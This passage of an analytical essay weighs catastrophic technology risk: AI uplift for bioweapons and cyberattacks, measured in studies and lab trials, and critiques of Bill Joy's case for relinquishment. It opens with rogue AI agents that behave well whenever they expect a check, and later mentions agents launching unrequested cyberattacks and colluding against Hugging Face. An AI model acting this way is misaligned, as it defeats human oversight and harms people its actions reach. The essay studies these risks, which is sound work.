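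Chassang acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI agents can plan ahead. Unlike a bacterium, which cannot hide its resistance from a laboratory test, an agent might behave well whenever it expects a check. He therefore also compares rogue agents to insurgents, who survive by hiding among a larger population and are easier to find when their neighbours report them. He proposes training ordinary agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and alert people.

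## AI capabilities that are dangerous in a single use

Flattery and loss of skill cause harm slowly, so developers and hospitals have time to notice and change course. Someone who used an AI model to start a pandemic would do most of the damage at once. This is a capability hazard because a single success is enough to cause the harm. Most research on this danger concerns people who might use AI as a tool. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, although agents have carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for.

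### Halving the number of users

Suppose that N people use a model over some period, and that each of them independently has the same chance, r, of using it to cause a catastrophe. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one catastrophe as

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

The table takes r to be 1 in 10 million, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

| Users | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance with half as many users |
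|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99% |

With a million users, halving their number roughly halves the chance of a catastrophe, but the remaining 4.9 per cent is still alarming. With 100 million users, halving makes almost no difference, because the expected number of people who succeed falls from ten to five and a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. By contrast, doctors who halve their use of an antibiotic can keep it working for years longer. To bring the chance of a catastrophe down to 1 per cent without turning away any of the 100 million users, the developer would have to cut r, the chance that any one user succeeds, to about 1 in 10 billion, a thousandth of its original value.

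The chance r that a user causes a catastrophe varies between users, since hardly any of them want to kill anyone, so r works better as an average. If 1 user in 100,000 would attempt a catastrophe and 1 attempt in 100 would succeed, r is 1 in 10 million. Appeals for moderation would be useless against this kind of danger, because most people could use the model half as often without affecting the risk, and the few who would attempt a catastrophe are the least likely to listen. If those few could be identified, excluding them would help far more than excluding half the public.

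The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some step is too hard for every user, whatever the model tells them, and that otherwise r is 2 in 10 million. The average value of r is still 1 in 10 million, but the chance of a catastrophe with 100 million users is now about 50 per cent. Users' chances can also rise together, for example if one finds a way round the model's safeguards and posts it online.

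The calculation also assumes that the first success does all the damage, which is roughly right for a disease that spreads worldwide on its own but wrong for break-ins to company networks.

### Amodei on ability and motive

Amodei took his heading from Joy's fear of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale requires both motive and ability, and that very few people have had both. Anyone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and discipline to do it.

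There have been exceptions. Amodei mentions Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of these attackers used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one. Similarly, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, said in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of expertise was one of the main reasons why past attempts to make biological weapons had failed.

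As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a population of 100 million, 1,000 people have the motive to cause harm and 10,000 have the skill. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, it would be about 0.01. An AI model that gave everyone the skill would raise the number to 1,000 without making anyone more malicious.

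Amodei thinks a model could do this by guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping whenever something went wrong, much as a support technician talks a customer through repairing a computer. This would be more useful than static instructions. He rejects the old objection that an attacker could already find everything they need through Google, since he thinks some key steps and much of the practical know-how are not online.

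Amodei takes more seriously the objection that people with a motive for a biological attack might not carry one out, even if they were able to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and takes months of patience that a disturbed person may not have. He would even bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he notes that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have put a great deal of time and effort into their plans, and that even if the motive is rare, one person acting on it is enough. Across millions of people and several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack.

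There is a little evidence about motive. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting. Some suspicious requests apparently came from state laboratories, which fit Amodei's argument less well because they already have trained staff and equipment.

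Amodei runs a company that sells AI models partly on its reputation for safety, so he has an interest in how people see these risks, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had been giving such warnings for years. A better reason to be cautious about his argument is that it depends on how much AI helps an unskilled person, which researchers can measure.

### From test scores to the laboratory

The problem first drew wide attention in 2022 through a demonstration by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who designed drugs by computer. They had their software, which normally avoided toxic molecules, look for them instead, and it proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The team did not make any of them. The demonstration showed that a drug designer's tool could also help design poisons, but the people using it were specialists, and a chemist would still have had to produce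 the substance.

Researchers later tested whether chatbots can give practical help in a laboratory. SecureBio and its partners wrote 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, choosing questions whose answers people could not easily look up. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that models in 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

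Novices get only part of the benefit of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the virology questions, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, above the experts but far below the latest models.

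Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked by themselves on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them any techniques. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous answers.

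In a trial run by the non-profit Active Site, four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

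So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Measures of partial progress slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it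 deserves less weight than the main result.

Making a weapon would be harder than the trial in some respects, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or combine the separate tasks into a single project. But they had only four hours a day for eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. A determined attacker might spend much longer.

AI seems to have helped so little for two reasons. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching others, and that better text answers would help little with those skills. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Joe Torres, who helped to run the trial, told Hindustan Times that their answers often looked plausible but were wrong. A later analysis of participants' conversations by SecureBio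 and the think tank RAND also found frequent errors, according to *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a November 2026 round-up from Homeland Security News Wire. Developers can correct errors more easily than they can teach a novice to handle cells, so later models may help more.

Small improvements at several steps could also add up. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that someone with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing them all. She concludes that an unskilled person would almost certainly fail even if AI helped with a few steps, which seems right. But if AI raised the chance at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 8.2 per cent, about ten times as much. Hong and colleagues did not see gains multiply in this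 way across their three core tasks, though with nine successes in total they could easily have missed such an effect.

### Cyberattacks and the developers' thresholds

In cybersecurity, a model can do the whole job itself, because the work involves no laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos Preview "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* (2026), a paper by the IT services company LTM, reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, more than any earlier model.

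A practice system usually has nobody watching for intruders, so a score of 73 per cent does not mean that the model could break into 73 per cent of well-defended companies. But Mythos Preview had also found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and people have already used AI in real attacks, including large-scale espionage by states. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. A software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to its customers much faster than anyone can immunise people against a new virus.

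Developers have to decide when results like these call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerned cyberattacks. On biology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models can do so, but it is still a reasonable basis for safeguards against a capability hazard, since the clearest proof that a model can help someone start a pandemic would come only after one had started.

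Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and its successors with stronger protections, including a second system that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, that system accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. By January 2026, Amodei believed that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a science degree in a subject other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

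The laboratory trial covers the same period and is less alarming. Its pooled estimate for a typical task makes a tripling unlikely, though a doubling remains possible. The two results may not conflict, because the areas in which Anthropic measured success may not have involved laboratory work. Where they differ, the independent trial is a more trustworthy guide to what novices could do in 2025, but it cannot show whether a 2026 model has crossed a threshold.

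### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2024 Normal Tech essay *AI safety is not a model property* that developers and governments look for danger in the wrong place. They say that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. They compare making a model that people cannot misuse to making a computer that people cannot use for bad things.

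Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask a colleague to read a document. The harm is in the document, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write every email of this kind would have to refuse ordinary office emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites instead.

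They see biological weapons in the same way. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the disease. Most questions an attacker would ask are ordinary biology questions. A model that was certain never to help a terrorist would therefore have to refuse all help with bioengineering, including work on medicines.

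Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think a developer can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by judging each question as it arrives. They want people to measure marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applied the argument to newer models. It points out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained a great deal, partly because they have better access to the systems they protect. The change was painful at times, as when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early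 years. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and computers remained available to the public.

This argument works well for cyberattacks, where each success does limited damage and defenders can learn from it, but it is weaker for a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker, unlike a business, can use AI without first reorganising how people work, so the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection. They rely instead on society getting better at blocking and surviving attacks, for example by screening orders placed with companies that make synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials.

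### When one success is enough

Stopping 99 per cent of phishing is a good result for an email scanner, but the same success rate may be too low against a capability hazard. The next table shows how the danger falls as defences stop more attempts, assuming 100 million users and an r of 1 in 10 million before any defences.

| Attempts stopped | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | over 99.9% |
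| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

Context therefore matters less here than it does with phishing, because a defence has to work almost every time. It still matters because defences can be combined. Three that each stop 90 per cent of attempts would together stop 99.9 per cent, provided they fail independently. DNA screening could be one and a model's refusal to help another. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the way people deploy it. RAND has warned that no single safeguard can prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

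Some defences outside the model have been weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026 no federal rule required American suppliers to screen their orders. By November the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but biosecurity experts gave them only qualified praise. Defences may also fail together, since a model that can help an attacker with laboratory work might help them evade screening too.

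The laboratory trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one important respect. The models scored well on written tests but did not turn novices into competent virologists, so anyone who had judged the danger from those scores alone would have overestimated it. Other results fit their account less well. Narayanan and Kapoor listed growing cells among the hard parts that would hold attackers back, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and AI helped most with that task. Many participants instead got stuck on assembling DNA, where the models gave them wrong information and better information might have helped.

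Experience with the internet also supports the sceptics. More than five billion people use it, and nobody is known to have used it to start a pandemic. If r were 1 in 10 million for the internet alone, about 500 people would have succeeded by now. r must have been below about 6 in 10 billion for there to have been even a 5 per cent chance of no successes. At that upper limit, 100 million people using the internet for as long would have about a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If AI tripled r, the chance would be about 16 per cent. The true numbers could be far lower, because the absence of known attacks gives only an upper limit on r.

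Amodei's argument implies a much larger increase, because he expects AI to give people an ability they did not have at all. The trial found nothing on that scale, which is evidence against his claim for the models of 2025 but only weak evidence against his forecast, because developers have released better models since. According to Enikos, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy told the New York Times in September 2026 that chatbots such as Claude had so far had a relatively limited effect on biosecurity. Experts in the same report worry more about models trained directly on DNA and other biological data, some of which can already design working viruses that do not exist in nature. The trial could not measure that danger because it compared chatbots with search engines.

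## The argument for relinquishment, premise by premise

Most of the safeguards that developers have adopted against dangerous uses of AI leave the technology in place. Joy wanted people to give some technologies up before anyone built them. He did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Interventions in complex systems bring serious surprises, as antibiotics and DDT did.
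2. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make such surprises, and deliberate attacks, fatal to humanity.
3. Defences against these technologies will fail or be just as dangerous.
4. People should therefore not pursue the knowledge behind the most dangerous technologies.
5. They can agree on this and check that everyone complies.

The argument for giving up knowledge also requires that people gain more in safety than they lose. Joy addressed this premise briefly, remarking that our material needs are limited. Critics began to reply within weeks, and several agreed with his warning more than with his proposed remedy.

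### Surprises in complex systems

Few people would dispute that complex systems produce surprises. Joy had learned this from 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, with what he considered limited success. Lazowska (2000), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that software errors in radiation-therapy machines had killed patients. He thought people were using systems too complex for engineers to make reliable.

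The harms from antibiotics and DDT were less surprising than they first seem. Fleming and Carson both gave early warnings, but doctors and farmers mostly carried on because other people bore much of the harm. Joy blamed complexity, but incentives mattered at least as much. Not being able to tell what an intervention will do is a reason to hold back, but when people know the harm and have no reason to stop, a government can change the rules.

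One could therefore object that Joy's examples support stewardship at least as well as relinquishment. Denmark stopped feeding antibiotics to healthy animals but kept treating sick ones, and the Stockholm Convention lets countries use DDT for disease control. Neither measure required anyone to give up knowledge. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) used antibiotics as evidence against relinquishment. He listed them, along with improved sanitation, among the advances that had freed people from plagues, and noted that Joy acknowledged this.

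Joy has a good reply, which is that stewardship takes time. Danish officials had time to correct the mistake of allowing avoparcin, because no single chicken farm could do irreparable damage. If someone released a self-copying organism, people might have no chance to learn from the mistake. The history of antibiotics and DDT shows that people misjudge complex systems and ignore warnings about them. Whether they should give up a technology for that reason depends on how much damage one misjudgement could do.

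### Whether the damage could be fatal to humanity

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of "making it through". Neither man could check his figure against past cases, so the estimates are mainly evidence that some well-informed people were worried.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had skipped most of the steps between a laboratory result and a catastrophe. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". In their view, Joy had gone straight from small molecules that copy themselves to a species of robots, and from computer simulations of tiny machines to real ones that nobody could control.

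Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake about nuclear power. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, cite the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. He thought only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Technical problems, cost, protests and regulation had all limited construction.

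Joy thought it quite likely that within 20 years someone would make the nanotechnology breakthrough needed for assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule. That period ended in 2020, and nobody has yet built an assembler that can copy itself and survive in the wild.

Brown and Duguid's forecasts about robots have proved less accurate. They wrote that an inability to learn "in any significant way" limited robots' intelligence, and that machines would lack common sense for a long time. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings zero on a scale of zero to five. AI models have since learned enough from their training to outscore virologists on questions about failed experiments. Brown and Duguid expected artificial life to pose little threat until machines could, among other things, hold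 a debate or organise a cartel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working together. People can no longer rely on machines being unable to learn or cooperate, though this does not show that machines will displace them.

More capable machines might still behave well. Bringsjord (2006) describes Joy's essay as a highly influential argument that nobody can ensure robots will always act ethically. Joy pointed to the unreliability of software and to a comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials, and Moravec thought superior robots would affect humans similarly in a completely free market. Neither point proves that engineers cannot make robots safe enough. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, yet people still cross bridges. But if a robot could help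 to wipe out humanity, it would have to meet a much stricter safety standard than a bridge does.

Brown and Duguid's other main objection was that society can slow a technology down. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in several countries resisted them. The seed company Monsanto then suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis made less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, while dealing with the crops StarLink contaminated was costing hundreds of millions.

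Such pressure works on companies because they need customers and permits, but it works less well on someone who wants to start an epidemic in secret. Brown and Duguid replied that laboratories belong to networks whose members watch one another's work. They admitted in a note that people who cut themselves off from others, such as Kaczynski, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That may have been true of a man with home-made bombs, but whether it remains true depends on how much new tools help a person working alone. Researchers tried to measure this by giving novices AI models in a laboratory.

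Brown and Duguid also doubted that anything self-copying could overrun the planet. It would need a suitable environment, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. People can also organise against a disease, unlike the native seaweeds that an Australasian species has been crowding out off the coast of France. These are reasonable arguments against extinction, but much weaker ones against an epidemic that kills tens of millions. If that is the worst outcome, Joy's case is somewhat weaker, though many people would still give up a good deal to prevent it.

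Exaggerated fears can also do harm. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. Brown and Duguid say that his method implied a 256-fold increase in population by 2000, when the real increase was about sixfold, and that his reasoning helped justify Britain's repressive Poor Laws. They still thought Malthus and Joy had done some good, because people who hear a warning can act on it. If so, a campaign for relinquishment might be one of the social forces Brown and Duguid were relying on.

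### Whether defences can keep up

Joy compared technological shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who knew about the discussions, thought expensive local defences might let through "only" a few per cent of the missiles, but that a national shield was nonsense. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system can attack the body. He concluded that shields against the new technologies would come too late, and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

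Antibiotics and DDT are themselves defences, against bacteria and disease-carrying insects. Brown and Duguid mention DDT as such a defence, to warn that people who alter an environment to protect themselves may harm other species. DDT is a better example of a defence with side effects than of an unforeseeable surprise. But Joy's own examples do not support his full claim, because both defences were well worth having. Resistance is a serious problem, yet hardly anyone believes that antibiotics have done as much harm as the infections they cured.

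One alternative to relinquishment is to develop defences before the dangers arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg explains that the aim is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and delay those that increase it. Engineers can modify the dangerous technology, as they did in the 1960s by adding electronic locks to nuclear weapons. They can also protect people from it, as seat belts do, or replace it with something safer, as solar power can replace coal.

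The order of inventions depends partly on chance. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines or antibiotics had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Vaccines would have mattered more than antibiotics against smallpox, which is viral. Quantum computers could eventually break nearly all current encryption, so cryptographers are now trying to get the order right by developing stronger encryption before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to do so.

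Another advantage of defences is that an organisation can build one without everyone else's agreement. If 20 organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of funding a useful defence, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The same arithmetic is a problem for relinquishment. If 20 laboratories each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing, the chance that at least one will do it is also about 88 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist curse. It can happen even if everyone means well, because the laboratory that most overestimates the experiment's value determines whether it goes ahead.

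Joy's claim that defences would be as dangerous as the technologies they guard against is false in some cases. A criminal may get round a program that screens orders for synthetic DNA, but the program cannot start an epidemic. The claim is more plausible when scientists make a virus spread more easily to prepare for such a virus, because they create the danger they are preparing for. Sandberg makes his strategy conditional on people being able to make the protective technology safe too.

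Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and communications. He expected critics to reply that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and he thought this strengthened his argument. People release more of them because they seem harmless, he argued, and the response is fairly relaxed for the same reason. He expected a vastly more intense response to a lethal replicator. But makers of antivirus software can learn from attacks that have already succeeded, and even an intense response to a new disease might begin only after many people were infected.

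Timing is therefore the strongest part of Joy's case against defences. Sandberg acknowledges that his strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because nobody can predict their many effects. He writes that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. He puts most weight on speeding up safety research, but the same principle includes slowing down dangerous work. Joy treated defences and relinquishment as alternatives, but a temporary halt to dangerous work can give defenders the time they need. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for a similar reason.

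### Which knowledge to give up

If defences fall short, somebody still has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought nobody could. His column *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) lists inventions that ended up being used in ways their makers hadn't intended. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor, but the main benefit was sharing information. Radar was a weapon of war before it became essential to air travel. People cannot even agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to make such judgements in advance. Dertouzos thus believed even more firmly than Joy that technology's effects are unpredictable, and he took this as a reason to continue developing it.

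In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil disagreed with Dertouzos, arguing that people don't need to foresee every use of a technology to recognise the danger if every college biology laboratory could make self-copying pathogens.

History offers some support to both men. According to Sandberg, Hiram Maxim said that the machine gun he had invented would make war impossible. Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. But long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg concludes that danger is easier to anticipate when it follows from a technology's defining feature. This is true of an experiment to make a virus more contagious,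 but Dertouzos's doubts carry more weight for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for everything from recipes to molecular biology.

Dertouzos also compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or cut off an enemy's head. He argued that human nature stays much the same, so the ratio of good uses to evil ones does too. Even if he is right, the ratio doesn't determine how much harm the evil uses do. If one person in a million is murderous, that person could kill a few people with an axe but might kill millions with an engineered virus.

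Kurzweil's main objection was that Joy wanted to give up too much at once. Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's argument that progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and other fields, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad. Kaczynski therefore wanted to get rid of all technology. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are entangled but thought the benefits were worth the risks. Biotechnology, for example, had already produced human insulin and more effective treatments for AIDS.

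Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous designs or uses while the wider field continues. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had drafted a guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also cited a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which tiny machines could copy themselves only with instructions from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could prevent unwanted copying.

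This works when designers can remove the dangerous feature and keep the rest. Kurzweil admitted that Merkle's design is impossible in biology, where cells carry their own instructions. A dangerous ability is also hard to remove from a general-purpose AI model because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, most of the questions an attacker would ask are ordinary biology questions.

Joy's position was closer to Kurzweil's than the *Wired* essay suggests. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in 2001, quoted a list of proposals that Joy had published in the Washington Post. Joy reserved relinquishment there for technologies so dangerous that it would be better if nobody ever had them. He also suggested international control of some technologies that are too dangerous to sell, and stricter liability, which companies would cover with insurance. But insurance has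 a limit because, as Joy had written in a note to his essay, no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere.

In The New York Review of Books in 2003, Dyson accepted that the dangers were real but objected to censoring science. He compared experiments to books in 1644, when the poet John Milton asked the English Parliament to let people print without a licence. Europe was in the middle of religious wars, so Parliament had good reason to think books could get people killed. Milton still wanted to punish a book only after it had done harm. Dyson thought this principle might also apply to experiments, though the organisers of the debate had asked him to take an extreme position.

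The comparison works badly for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because punishing anyone afterwards would do little good. Dyson's best example also departs from Milton's rule. He praised the biologists who stopped all gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s and then drew up rules that forbade the most dangerous ones. These rules were a form of fine-grained relinquishment, which the scientists imposed on themselves before any harm had occurred.

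The philosopher Max More objected that giving up useful research would do harm. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had likewise made relinquishment look like a small sacrifice. He argued that billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and that those who died waiting would be victims of the policy.

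A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let R₀ be the chance of a catastrophe if research continues, R₁ the chance if people try to give it up, L the number of lives a catastrophe would cost, and B the number lost because nobody developed useful treatments. Counting only lives, relinquishment is worthwhile if

(R₀ − R₁) × L > B

If L is one billion and B is five million, relinquishment saves lives on balance when it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Unlike Pascal's argument, Joy's does not need an infinite loss or a vanishingly small probability. It does need relinquishment to lower the risk (R₁ < R₀), and More denied that it would. He added that survival is not the only thing of value, so better odds would not necessarily make relinquishment right.

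Dertouzos would have waited for evidence of danger and been ready to stop when the danger was imminent. Joy could answer that people can reopen a field they closed unnecessarily, but cannot withdraw an idea that others have copied. This argument is strong for a short delay when someone has identified a serious danger. It weakens as the delay grows, because reopening the field does not help patients who died while it was closed.

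### Agreement and verification

Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. Nuclear weapons inspectors could rely on conspicuous tests and easily measured radiation. The new technologies would be harder to monitor because the same companies and methods would serve both legitimate and forbidden purposes. Inspectors would need access to computer systems as well as buildings, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

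Brown and Duguid thought that individual refusal was a weak answer to the danger Joy described, and called for new institutions like those governments created for nuclear power. Institutions can also fail. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single body can decide and enforce the rules, and that they tend to fail under the opposite conditions. The United States largely failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s because code is so easy to copy and send abroad.

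By these standards, AI is a mixed case. Training the most powerful models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find. But many people want these models, several countries and companies are competing to produce them, and anyone can copy a finished model's weights as easily as encryption software.

In More's view, relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail. But the alternatives also restrict liberty. Kurzweil rejected broad bans but wanted police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and he noted that intelligence agencies already had software that picked out particular words in telephone calls. People lose privacy whether a government monitors laboratories to enforce a ban or monitors the public to catch attackers, and a narrow ban that affects a few laboratories might well intrude on fewer of them.

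More's most serious practical objection was that careful people would obey a ban while dangerous ones ignored it. The Extropy Institute replied that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people. Kurzweil also warned that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

A hypothetical case shows when they would be right. Suppose that ten laboratories work on a dangerous technology. Nine are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The tenth is reckless and has a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

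1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

| What happens | Reckless laboratory's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| All ten continue | 10% | 18% |
| The careful nine stop, with no other effect | 10% | 10% |
| They stop, and the world loses their defences | 20% | 20% |
| They stop, and the reckless one has less to copy | 5% | 5% |

Partial relinquishment lowers the risk in two of the three cases where the careful laboratories stop. More's view is right only if their work does more to protect the world from the reckless laboratory, for example by producing a vaccine, than to add to the danger. He did not consider that a reckless laboratory might depend on careful ones for published methods, trained staff or software. The balance between protection and added danger probably differs between fields. In cybersecurity it may well support More's view, because defenders need the same tools as attackers.

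More concluded that open societies should speed up the development of advanced technologies so that they could defend themselves. Joy thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because one is very hard to end. If every government followed More's advice, each would see the others accelerating and take that as further reason to do the same. The advice could therefore be right for a single country and still lead to a bad outcome for all of them. Only an agreement that covered the main competitors would avoid this, and Joy gave few details of how to reach one.

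### The argument without antibiotics and DDT

Joy's case for relinquishment would lose little without antibiotics and DDT. Terrorists intend the harm they cause, so the danger they pose does not depend on unexpected consequences. For accidents, a dangerous virus escaping from a laboratory would have been a better example than resistance, because a single failure could do lasting damage.

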